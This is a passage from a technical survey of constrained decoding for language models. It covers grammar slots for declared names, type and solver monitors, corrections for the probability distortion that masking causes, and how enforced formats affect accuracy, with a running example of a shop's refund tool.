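The program written so far thus adds to the grammar for the rest of the program. Names declared inside a block leave the environment when the block ends, as they would in a compiler. In a recorded run of the matrix example, an ordinary rule that accepted any identifier allowed 32,451 first tokens, while the slot allowed only tokens that began the name of a declared buffer.

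The second step needs care because the names may come from outside. A database column's name could contain a quotation mark or a vertical bar, which both have a meaning in grammar notation, so the software escapes such characters to make them count as plain text. The list also needs the parentheses around it, because without them the rule would split at the vertical bar into two fragments, each with half of the function call. Zhang and colleagues tested this with deliberately awkward names, and the engine accepted all 90 valid strings and rejected all 772 invalid ones.

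They prove that if every position for a name has a slot, and the engine masks correctly, then every name the model writes was in the environment when the model wrote it. The grammar doesn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong name, so it could still multiply the wrong two buffers.

A slot can also have no valid options, for instance when a query needs a column name before the program has created any table. By default, the system then uses a looser rule that accepts any identifier. This gives up the guarantee at that position, but the system restores it as soon as the environment contains a valid option. Because the lack of options reveals the missing declaration before the model produces a token, the software could instead have the model revise its plan.

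### Why no stock of finished grammars is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that compiling many grammars beforehand and selecting among them as the text develops cannot work either. Their proof covers any finite collection of grammars in which each position for a name either has a fixed list of allowed names or allows every name. The selector can be arbitrarily sophisticated and may read the entire text so far before choosing a grammar. To work, the system must never allow an undeclared name and never block a declared one that could lead to a valid program.

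The argument takes only a few lines:

1. Take a text that declares exactly one name, $n$, and has reached a point where it must use a name.
2. To exclude undeclared names, the list at this point may contain nothing except $n$.
3. To avoid blocking a valid continuation, the list must contain $n$. It is therefore exactly $\{n\}$.
4. There are infinitely many possible names, and each needs a different list, but the collection has only finitely many lists. Two different names must share one, which contradicts step 3.

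However good the selector is, it can only pick from the existing lists. The theorem also applies to TagDispatch with a fixed set of grammars, which can choose the right form for the arguments but cannot supply a new name.

If only $n$ names are possible, a finite collection of grammars does exist, with one for each of the $2^n$ sets of declared names. But a shop with four-digit order numbers has 10,000 possible names and would need $2^{10000}$ grammars to cover every set of orders, so the theorem still holds for practical purposes.

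### Results on TileLang, SQL and P4

In TileLang, when the grammar accepted any identifier as a buffer name, none of the programs from models of 0.6, 20, 27 and 120 billion parameters compiled. With slots, 75% of the smallest model's programs compiled, as did 83% of the 20-billion model's and 67% of the 27-billion model's. None of the remaining failures involved a missing name. Each figure comes from only 12 programs, so the differences between models mean little.

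A larger model alone did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 236 billion parameters, kept writing `T.Buffer`, which belongs to a related language, where TileLang expects `T.Tensor`. All eight initial unconstrained programs used such incompatible forms. Under the TileLang grammars, the model produced 20 programs with no ghost references, and 19 of them also computed the right numbers.

On P4, a language for programming network switches, all eight programs compiled with slots and none without.

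The SQL experiments are more informative because they include other remedies. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and the measure was execution match, the share of queries that return the same rows as a reference query. On 30 harder tasks, each run three times, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76% unconstrained and 100% with slots that held the columns of the relevant table. On a separate set of 60 samples, Zhang and colleagues compared the slots with cheaper methods:

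| Method | Execution match | Nonexistent columns | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 70% | 11 | 22.9 |
| Valid columns listed in the prompt | 93% | 4 | 17.2 |
| Up to four attempts | 90% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Slots | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

Listing the columns in the prompt achieves most of the gain, even with a tiny model, and a larger model might need no more than that for simple queries. The 100% also needs some qualification, because the SQL grammar that Zhang and colleagues print as an example already contains the words around the column, including the table name, which leaves the model less to get wrong. On a set of simple queries, the result was 85% when the slot allowed any column in the database and 100% when it allowed only columns from the right table.

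Another weakness of retrying is that it depends on an error message. In CMake, a tool for building software, 8 of the 11 types of error that Zhang and colleagues observed produced no message. For example, CMake treats a misspelled variable as an empty string. A slot prevents the model from writing the misspelled name.

The extra work reduced throughput by 10.6 to 17.8% compared with XGrammar alone, and by 17.3% on average compared with unconstrained generation. This slowdown seems acceptable for code that goes straight to a compiler or a database.

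### Order numbers in the shop

The same method works for the `order_id` argument of the refund tool. Suppose Ben has logged in and a lookup has returned his order, number 1182. The environment then contains only that order number, so the rule for the arguments becomes `{"order_id": "1182", "amount": ` followed by a number and a closing brace. The model cannot write any other order number there, whatever anyone has typed in the chat. In Ana's conversation, the lookup returns 1204, so the model cannot generate `refund(1182, 60)`.

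The closest experiment by Zhang and colleagues used `git checkout`, which switches between branches of a software project. When the slot for the branch name allowed only the project's actual branches, all eight commands named a real one. When it allowed any identifier, the model invented eight plausible names. A new branch enters the environment only after the command that creates it has run, just as an order number would enter only after a lookup.

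The shop, however, doesn't need to change the grammar in the middle of an output. The lookup result arrives as a tool message between two of the model's outputs, so the application can write the current order numbers into a new grammar before the next output begins. With XGrammar-2's cache, this takes little computation because only the list of numbers is new. The grammar must change mid-output when a name is introduced and used in the same output, as in a script that creates a variable and then refers to it.

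Some of the defaults for code would be dangerous here:

- **Empty slots.** If no lookup has succeeded, falling back to any identifier would let the model write any order number. The application should withdraw the refund tool instead.
- **New names.** A program may declare its own variables, and *To Know is to Construct* (2026) describes a memory system for agents in which the model can likewise add new concepts to its list of permitted keys. In the shop, only a tool result may add an order number. Otherwise Ana could type "1182" and get it into the environment.
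- **Facts that change.** The proofs by Zhang and colleagues assume that an attribute keeps its value once recorded. Whether the shop has already refunded an order is an attribute that changes, so a separate check has to cover it.

If Ben has two orders, the model may also refund the wrong one, since both are in the list. The slot also depends on the lookup returning only orders that the customer is entitled to see, which is a matter of permissions rather than grammar.

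### Rules about types and meaning

A list of existing order numbers is enough to restrict which order numbers a model may output, but other rules depend on how the parts of an output fit together. In a typed programming language, for example, a variable may exist but hold text where the program requires a number.

Checking this on unfinished code is hard because the code that follows may fix an apparent error. Nagy and colleagues give the example `1 + myString`. If the program needs a number here, the expression is wrong so far, but the model may write `.length` next, which makes it a valid sum. The monitor therefore has to check whether any continuation leads to the required type.

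In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for this purpose. They defined a small typed language modelled on TypeScript, then built automata for unfinished code, first for names and literal values, then for expressions and complete statements. When an expression is unfinished, the monitor searches for a sequence of operations that leads from the expression's current type to the required one.

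Their monitor enforces only types. ChopChop, the framework of Nagy and colleagues, lets programmers write their own rules as pruners, functions that take a set of possible programs and remove the ones that break the rule. In the earlier example, the output must be a sum of odd integers with an even total. Suppose the model has written "1+2". The 2 might be finished or might be the start of a longer number. For each reading, ChopChop builds a description of all the programs that could result. There are infinitely many, but the description is finite because it can refer to itself, as grammar rules do. One pruner removes every program that contains an even number, and another removes those with an odd total. If any program is left, generation continues. If the model wrote a plus sign next, the 2 would be finished and the pruners would remove every program.

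Nagy and colleagues tested type safety on 72 TypeScript tasks with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures, for 1,080 runs per method. A run counted as a success if the code compiled.

| Method | Runs that compiled |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 72% |
| Grammar only | 60% |
| ChopChop with a type pruner | 86% |
| Mündler and colleagues | 96% |

The grammar alone did worse than no constraint because it covered only a small part of TypeScript and blocked valid code outside that part. Mündler and colleagues' tool supports more of the language, which explains most of its lead over ChopChop.

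In another test, the models had to rewrite a formula without changing its meaning. ChopChop succeeded in 118 of 150 runs, while unconstrained generation never did, largely because the models added explanations or used the wrong language. When the prompt asked for clear markers around the code, unconstrained generation succeeded in 26 runs and ChopChop in 124. A grammar alone succeeded in 39. That grammar allowed CodeLlama-7B to write "Here is an equivalent refactored version", because a row of words is a valid series of function calls in this language.

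Even a correct monitor can leave the model stuck. In one program constrained only by a grammar, CodeLlama-7B declared `divisors` as a constant and tried to reduce it several lines later. A type monitor would have blocked the later line, but the mistake was the declaration, which was legal when the model wrote it. Nagy and colleagues report that the model usually fails to recover after such a conflict. It may add blank space and comments, or nest arithmetic so deeply that the checker runs out of time.

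ChopChop checks each token after the model has picked it, instead of computing a full mask. The check took about 50 to 560 milliseconds per token on average, depending on the task, model and temperature, while CodeLlama-13B itself took 81 milliseconds per token. The check is thousands of times slower than a grammar mask, but often still tolerable for a short piece of code.

In *SEM-CTRL*, Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo write their rules as answer set grammars, which combine grammar rules with logical conditions and background facts. For a planning task, the facts might include where each object is and what a robot can lift. Masking alone doesn't prevent outputs that are valid but poor, so their software also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different continuations that the rules allow and spends more effort on the promising ones. The tests covered tasks whose rules someone can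 write down completely, such as planning and combinatorial puzzles. On these tasks, small models with this method outperformed larger ones and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

### When a solver has to decide

Some rules depend on the values that variables might have when a program runs. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, give this unfinished C function as an example:

```
void foo(int num) {
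  int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
  *x = 16 / num;
```

The function calls `malloc`, which returns a null pointer if no memory is available. Writing to `*x` is then an error. The division is also unsafe because `num` could be zero. No later line can repair either problem, so the monitor should have prevented the third line. If the model had first written `if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;`, the same line would be safe and the monitor should allow it.

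AGDecode describes such rules with attribute grammars, which attach values to the parts of a program and specify how to compute them. For example, an expression passes its type up to the statement that contains it, and a statement passes the list of known variables down to its expressions. The rule for division adds the condition that the divisor is not zero. AGDecode inserts placeholders for the parts that the model hasn't written yet. It then translates everything into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, to check whether the placeholders can be filled in a way that satisfies all the rules.

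With a perfect solver, the method would be both sound and complete, as Maghera and colleagues prove. Real solvers sometimes run out of time without an answer, and the developer has to decide what happens then:

- In conservative mode, the software rejects the token. Nothing unsafe gets through, but it may block valid programs.
- In speculative mode, the software accepts the token and checks again after more text. Generation continues, but the unfinished text may already contain an error.

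Maghera and colleagues ran the speculative mode on 77 C programming tasks with CodeLlama-13B and a limit of five seconds per query. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of the queries timed out, depending on the temperature. Rejecting a token typically took one or two milliseconds, but confirming that a token was acceptable usually took one to two seconds. Even without the timeouts, confirmation is far too slow to run on every token of a long program.

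Most of the timeouts occurred in the middle of an expression, and they had little to do with the length of the program. After `arr[i`, the solver has to consider `i + 1`, `i * 2`, a longer name that begins with "i", and everything else that could follow. Once the statement is complete, only one possibility remains and the query becomes easy. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the ends of statements and going back if a check fails. Their prototype cannot go back, and when a late check fails, any token accepted since the previous check could be the cause.

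The evidence that AGDecode makes programs safer consists of examples. In one, deleting the line that checked a pointer caused the monitor to block a later use of that pointer. The paper reports no overall rate of safe, complete programs, and AGDecode's rules for C don't include a full model of memory, so many memory errors remain possible.

The choice between the two modes depends on what happens to unfinished output. A code editor can use the speculative mode, because nobody runs the program before the final check. An agent whose commands take effect as soon as they are complete needs a definite answer from the solver before each one. If the solver cannot give it, the command has to wait or go to a person.

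## How masking shifts probabilities, and how sampling can correct it

A correct mask guarantees a valid output, but it can also change which valid outputs the model is likely to produce. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The mask then forbids the obvious next letters, "age", and no sensible continuation remains. The mask allowed "mortg" because a valid ending existed, however unlikely the model was to write it.

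### The faithful target

A restriction should ideally remove the forbidden outputs and leave the rest alone. If the model finds one valid output twice as likely as another, the first should still be twice as likely once the restriction applies. Only one distribution has this property for every pair of valid outputs:

$$P(y \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(y)}{Z} \quad \text{for } y \in R(c), \qquad Z = \sum_{y' \in R(c)} p(y')$$

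Here $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for the complete output $y$, and $Z$ is the probability that the model would produce a valid output without a mask. Invalid outputs have probability zero under this distribution, which is the faithful target.

Masking tokens at each step changes the distribution that outputs are sampled from. Suppose an output can legally begin with token A or token B. The model gives A a higher probability, but almost everything it would write after A is invalid.

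| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid finish | Product | Share under masking | Share under the faithful target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

Out of 1,000 unconstrained outputs, 900 would begin with A, and 9 of those would be valid. The other 100 would begin with B, and 90 of those would be valid. So 9 of the 99 valid outputs would begin with A. Masking instead begins 900 of 1,000 outputs with A, then forces each of them into one of the few endings the rules allow.

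*AdapTrack* (Li, Li, Li and Jin, 2025) reports the same pattern in code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library wants a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion, at 57%, is `matrix_rank`, which no longer works in this version. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, has 0.2%. The mask has to allow the token `matrix`, since `matrix_power` begins with it. Once the model has written `matrix_`, the mask blocks `rank`, which held 99.6% of the probability. As a result, the model produces `matrix_power` 58% of the time and the correct function 20% of the time. Under the faithful target, the correct function would be almost a hundred times as likely as `matrix_power`.

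### The exact correction

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that the model, running without a mask, would finish the text $x$ validly. The probability that it writes token $v$ next and then finishes validly is $p(v \mid x)\,\Phi(xv)$. Dividing by the probability of a valid finish from $x$ gives the faithful next-token distribution, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\,\Phi(xv)}{\Phi(x)}$$

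Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text confirms that the formula is right. Each $\Phi$ in a numerator cancels against the same $\Phi$ in the next denominator. What remains is $p(y)$ times the last $\Phi$, which is 1 for a complete valid output, divided by the first, which is $Z$. (Some classifier-steered methods use the same formula, with a classifier's estimate in place of $\Phi$.)

Masking in effect sets $\Phi$ to 1 for every legal token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gives the right next-token probabilities only if $\Phi$ is the same for all legal tokens. A yes-or-no field meets this condition if the software stops after one token, because both answers are then certain to be valid.

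When the condition fails, $Z$ limits how far masking can distort the probabilities. Masking divides a valid output's probability $p(y)$ by the legal share at each step, which is never more than 1, so the result is at least $p(y)$. The target is $p(y)/Z$, so the shortfall is at most $p(y)(1/Z - 1)$. Over all valid outputs, these shortfalls add up to at most $1 - Z$. For example, if a model follows the format unaided 98% of the time, an exact mask misplaces at most 2% of the probability, provided that generation always finishes.

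That misplaced share is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example with A and B, it is 0.81. Nie and colleagues measured a distance of 0.996 when Qwen3-8B had to write 16 correctly nested brackets, which the unconstrained model managed about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) measures a similar bias in masked diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of generating it left to right.

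$\Phi$ is hard to compute even with the formula, because it sums over every possible continuation. Nie and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, meaning at least as hard as a large class of difficult counting problems. This holds even for a language model that ignores all preceding text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a rule as simple as "the text has a fixed length and ends with the stop token". Practical remedies either estimate $\Phi$ or sample in a way that does not require it.

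### Drawing whole outputs again

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, which generates an output without a mask, discards it if it is invalid, and starts again. The accepted outputs follow the faithful target exactly. On average this takes $1/Z$ attempts, or about ten in the example with A and B. The method is impractical if only one output in 100,000 is valid.

The software has to discard the whole text, because redrawing only the illegal token keeps the text before it, including an unfortunate choice of A, and produces exactly the same distribution as a mask.

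In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the problem of matching the faithful target under a grammar and proposed an algorithm called ASAp. ASAp generates each output with a mask and records the invalid continuations it finds. It uses this record to compute an upper bound on $\Phi$, then adjusts the probabilities for the next output using that bound. The samples approach the target over time, but the early ones are biased. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the slowness to rules with many possible errors, each of which the algorithm has to discover separately.

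*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS; Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps a similar record but returns to rejection sampling. Suppose the grammar allows sums of zeros and ones, such as `1+0+1`, and the model writes `0++`, which no ending can make valid.

- Plain rejection sampling discards the text and learns nothing.
- Adaptive rejection sampling, an older method, also records that `0++` is invalid and never draws it again. With the probabilities in Parys and colleagues' example, this removes 9% of the model's total probability from future attempts.
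- CARS also records every other illegal token at each position it passed: all illegal first tokens, all illegal tokens after `0`, and all illegal tokens after `0+`. The grammar engine can supply these lists anyway. This removes more than 60%.

CARS stores the invalid beginnings in a trie, together with the probability of avoiding all of them from each point onward. It then samples with the correction formula, using these probabilities instead of $\Phi$. Where CARS hasn't explored, the model generates without restriction, and if the output becomes invalid, CARS starts again from the beginning. Since only invalid outputs ever lose probability, valid outputs keep their relative probabilities. Parys and colleagues prove that every accepted output, including the first, follows the target distribution exactly, and that the chance of acceptance never falls.

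They measured the drawback with Llama 3.1 8B by having it write 100 new molecules in a chemical notation and translate questions into SQL. The comparison includes Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly proposes changes to an output and accepts or rejects each one.

| Method | Attempts for 100 molecules | Attempts per SQL query | Follows the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100 | 1.00 | No |
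| Plain rejection | 793 | 2.06 | Exactly |
| Adaptive rejection | 220 | 1.39 | Exactly |
| CARS | 183 | 1.11 | Exactly |
| MCMC, ten steps | 1,000 | 10.00 | Approximately |

For SQL, CARS needs little more computation than masking, but plain rejection is practical too because the model usually gets the syntax right. CARS saves more when the format is strict and unfamiliar. In a test with XML files, it produced 100 valid files in 440 attempts, while neither plain nor adaptive rejection reached 100 in 2,000 attempts.

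CARS works poorly when failures have little in common. If a rule requires a particular word as the twentieth token, the model can break it after a huge number of different beginnings, so each failure rules out very little probability. With the Qwen models, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid files within the budget on one SQL test-file task.

### Weighting several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps the mask and corrects for it by generating several drafts at once. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it for code and other formal notations. Every draft, or particle, starts with a weight of 1, and the software repeats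 three steps:

1. **Extend.** Each draft draws its next token under the mask.
2. **Reweight.** The software multiplies each draft's weight by the share of probability that was legal at that step.
3. **Resample.** It draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, which copies the promising ones and drops most of the others. All weights then become equal again.

Finding the legal share takes no extra computation, because softmax already divides by it when the mask is applied. In the example, suppose 100 drafts have chosen their first token, 90 of them A and 10 of them B, and the next token decides whether the text is valid. After A, only 1% of the probability is legal, so each of those drafts gets a weight of 0.01, for a total of 0.9. The drafts with B get 0.9 each, for a total of 9. A's share of the weight is then 0.9 out of 9.9, or 9%, which is the correct share.

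This works less well with few drafts. With ten, there is a 35% chance that all of them begin with A, and reweighting cannot add B if no draft begins with it. Averaged over all runs, A's share with ten drafts would be 39%, well below 90% but still far above 9%. With 50 drafts it would be about 11%.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. For example, Loula and colleagues ran unfinished Python programs on a test case and set a draft's weight to zero if it crashed. These slow checks improved accuracy more than the correction for masking did. The correction alone raised accuracy from 56% to 60% on SQL and made no significant difference on a planning task. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may do less harm in such formal tasks than in ordinary prose.

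More computation doesn't guarantee a better answer. On one task in *GrammarRL* (2026), SMC with ten drafts scored 0.24, while greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, scored 0.34. GrammarRL moves the extra computation into training, using reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the grammar. The adapted model scored about 0.55 with a single greedy pass.

Lipkin and colleagues adapted SMC to rules that only a slow, arbitrary program can check, where computing even one full mask would take too long. Their software draws a token, checks it, and, if it is illegal, excludes it and draws again. It usually needs only two or three checks per step. By itself, this procedure gives the same distribution as a mask, and it ran about 50 times faster in a pattern-matching test.

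Without a full mask, however, the software doesn't know the legal share $L$ that SMC needs for its weights. It therefore continues drawing until it finds a second legal token, and estimates

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the total number of rejected tokens and $\psi$ is the probability of those rejected before the first success. Individual estimates can be far off. If one illegal token holds 99% of the probability and the legal ones share the remaining 1%, the estimate is 0.005 in 99% of cases and 0.5 or 1 in the others. But the average is exactly 0.01, and SMC remains correct with estimates that are right on average. On JSON tasks, the share of outputs that satisfied the schema rose from 78% with token-level rejection to 90% with five weighted drafts, while the time per task rose from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. (The 78% is below 100% because the checker could detect only some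 violations before the document was complete.)

Better initial drafts would reduce the number needed. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) improves them in two ways. The first is a mask that accounts for the length limit. An ordinary JSON mask lets the model open one brace after another until no room remains to close them. For rules that a finite-state machine can express, the method works backwards from the last token to find which states can still reach an accepting state in the steps left. It then masks every token that leads to any other state, which guarantees a complete, valid output within the limit.

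Their second method estimates how likely a valid finish is, not just whether one exists. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text with a fixed number of internal states, to imitate the language model. By combining it with the finite-state machine, they can calculate the chance of a valid finish exactly. The result is exact only for the hidden Markov model, but SMC's weights correct for the difference between it and the language model. On function calls, keyword-based sentences and SQL, SMC with these estimates came close to the target using significantly fewer drafts than with ordinary masks.

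### Correcting a single draft

AdapTrack, the method of Li, Li, Li and Jin, works on a single draft and sometimes goes back. In the PyTorch example, the model chooses `matrix` with a probability of 60.46%. When `matrix_rank` turns out to be illegal, AdapTrack recalculates and finds that the probability of `matrix` should have been 0.55%. To avoid the wasted work of starting again every time, it keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46, about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks a different token. Overall, `matrix` is chosen and kept 0.55% of the time, which matches the corrected probability. When a discovery changes the probabilities only slightly, AdapTrack rarely goes back.

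AdapTrack corrects only for the errors its search has found so far, so it follows the model's distribution given what it has found. On function names taken from real GitHub code, it improved on masking by up to 39%, and going back a short distance was enough. As with rejection and SMC, a chat application can't show the user the text while the model is writing, because the software may still withdraw it.

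A learned estimate of $\Phi$ avoids both extra drafts and backtracking. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and run the parser over them. At every step they record the parser's position, the partly written word and the next token, and label the step by whether the whole output was valid. A small classifier trained on these records estimates how likely the output is to end up valid. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of this estimate to the masked logits, which multiplies each legal token's probability by the estimate. Since the mask stays in place, a bad estimate can distort the probabilities but cannot let an invalid token through.

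They tested the method on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, using KL divergence to measure how far each output distribution was from the target. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, which they stopped after 100 samples. It was faster than masking because the model took fewer long detours. The evidence for SQL is thin because Özgü and colleagues tried only four queries. The correction helped on three and made the fourth worse.

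Nie and colleagues tested an estimate that takes even less computation, which adds up the probability of the tokens that would be legal one step ahead. It reduced the distance from the target by 14% on nested brackets but increased it for some JSON formats. An exact calculation, possible for such small grammars, reduced the distance on the brackets by 97%.

### When validity depends on tool results

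In the shop, whether a refund is valid depends on the login and the order lookup. Validity is therefore a property of the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of an agent's actions and the results it gets back. The faithful target has the same form as before, but over trajectories instead of texts.

CARS can handle this by storing complete histories, tool results included, in its trie. But an agent that logs the customer in and then reads the order is in the same position as one that did these things in the opposite order, and the trie keeps the two on separate branches. CARS may have to learn the same lesson on both. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, let histories share what the sampler has learned if an abstraction $\phi$ assigns them the same state. Sharing is safe if the abstraction preserves validity:

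$$\phi(h) = \phi(h') \;\Rightarrow\; L(h) = L(h')$$

Here $L(h)$ is the set of continuations that complete the history $h$ into a valid trajectory. For a small system, a program can verify this by checking that histories in the same state match on whether the task is over and whether it succeeded, and that each action takes them all to the same next state.

The main test by Shihab and colleagues closely resembles the shop. An agent takes up to six actions, each of which is logging in, checking ownership, reading, refunding or stopping. A valid trajectory contains exactly one successful refund, after a login, a read and a check that confirms ownership. The abstraction records which of these steps have happened, what the ownership check returned, how many refunds the agent has made and how many actions remain. When they left out the result of the ownership check, the sampler excluded every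 valid trajectory. More generally, they prove that the distance between the sampler's distribution and the target equals the share of valid probability that a faulty abstraction removes, as long as some remains.

Because the workflows are small, every trajectory could be listed and the target computed directly. Stateful CARS matched the target to within $10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, even when only about one trajectory in 17 million was valid. Local masking was up to 0.97 away. It already used the tool results and blocked every action that made a valid finish impossible, so its bias came entirely from not accounting for how likely a valid finish was.

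But ordinary CARS is just as exact, and it needed about 6% fewer sampling steps than Stateful CARS when both had the same information. With action probabilities from Qwen models, the two showed no clear difference. Shihab and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that Stateful CARS needed fewer steps. Stateful CARS stored its exclusions in about a sixth of the space ordinary CARS used, but its computation can grow exponentially with the number of actions. In their measurements, the number of histories roughly tripled with each added action.

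Both methods also assume that the software can abandon a failed attempt and start again. This works in a simulation, but in a real shop the agent might already have sent an email or paid a refund, so it would first have to plan on a copy of the system.

### When the distortion matters

None of these corrections changes which outputs are permitted. A sound mask prevents Ana from getting Ben's refund whether or not the probabilities are faithful. Masking alone is enough for an application that needs one valid output and whose model usually follows the format.

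The distortion does matter when an application relies on how often an answer appears. Developers sometimes sample many answers to the same question and take the most common one, or treat its share of the samples as a confidence level. In the example with A and B, masked sampling would make A look 90% certain, although the model's own probability of A, given a valid output, is 9%. Taking more samples would not reveal the error, because they would all come from the same distorted distribution.

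The shift in probabilities also matters when the outputs need to be varied. Fuzzers look for bugs by feeding a program many slightly altered files. A fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of an XML parser's code when it started from files generated by CARS, compared with 7,115 when it started from files generated with masking.

Masking can make even a single output worse if the model's preferred answer is illegal and the mask leads to a poor substitute, as with `matrix_power`. In Parys and colleagues' SQL test, 52.5% of masked queries were correct, compared with 57.8% of CARS queries. The faithful target only preserves the model's own relative probabilities, though, so it doesn't correct a model that is confidently wrong.

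A developer can tell which situation applies by generating about a hundred outputs without a mask and counting the valid ones. If 90 are valid, the simplest remedy is to sample up to three times without the mask and apply it only if all three outputs are invalid, which would happen about once in a thousand requests.

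## What a strict format does to answers, refusals and tool use

Models often answer worse when they have to use a JSON format, even though the format should affect only how the answer is written. One possible reason is that masking shifts the model's probabilities. Asking for a format can also change what the model writes before any mask applies, and a grammar can exclude something the model needs to write, such as a refusal or a tool call.

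### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that requiring a strict format could make models of that time worse at reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) in ordinary text, but only 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with specified fields. Only about one answer in 800 failed to parse, so broken JSON can't explain the drop. In a task about joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5's JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so the model gave its answer before working it out. Formats often helped with classification, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses in JSON mode.

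These experiments did not show how much of the damage came from the mask and how much from the instructions. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in *The Format Tax*. They gave mathematics, science and logic questions to six open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt plus a grammar mask. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 already showed it without the mask.

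Models tend to write less when they fill in a form, which probably explains much of the loss. In the same study, 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free answers to the same questions. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed the most, at a rate of more than 40%.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano performed as well, or nearly as well, when the prompt asked for a format. Stronger models have come out since, so asking for JSON probably reduces the performance of the leading commercial models very little. A mask can still hurt performance if the format is unfamiliar. With an XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its predecessor did well with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect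 that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking the final answer never lowers accuracy if the permitted set contains the correct answer and the prompt, required format and preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because masking never lowers the probability of a permitted output, as the previous section explained. For example, if the model would write the correct answer with a probability of 0.6, and the permitted tokens' shares of the probability at each step of that answer multiply to 0.8, the mask raises the answer's probability to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

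Their experiments agree with the proof. In one, six Qwen models reasoned freely about the last-letter task, and a larger model then extracted each answer as plain text. A mask that enforced the format and excluded impossible answers during extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. If the mask also restricts the reasoning, the proof no longer applies, and accuracy can rise or fall.

A result in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, every output fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. When the schema was enforced, every output still fitted it, but only 48% were correct. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, one 30-minute meeting was entered as 180 minutes.

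An exact mask alone could hardly have caused this, because it barely affects a model that already follows the format. Either something else differed between the runs, such as the prompt, or the grammar excluded valid ways of writing the entry. Many engines fix the order of the fields, for example, even though JSON Schema does not. Ray doesn't isolate the cause, but another small model in the study, SmolLM2, scored differently on two serving engines with the same schema. Developers who turn on a mask for a model that already follows the format should recheck the values as well as the syntax.

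### Reasoning before the mask

If the format mainly gets in the way of the reasoning, the obvious remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the grammar only to the answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tried two versions of this:

- **Two calls.** The model answers freely, and a second call converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.
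- **Hidden reasoning.** The model thinks in a scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This improved 43 comparisons and lowered 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It did not help with writing tasks.

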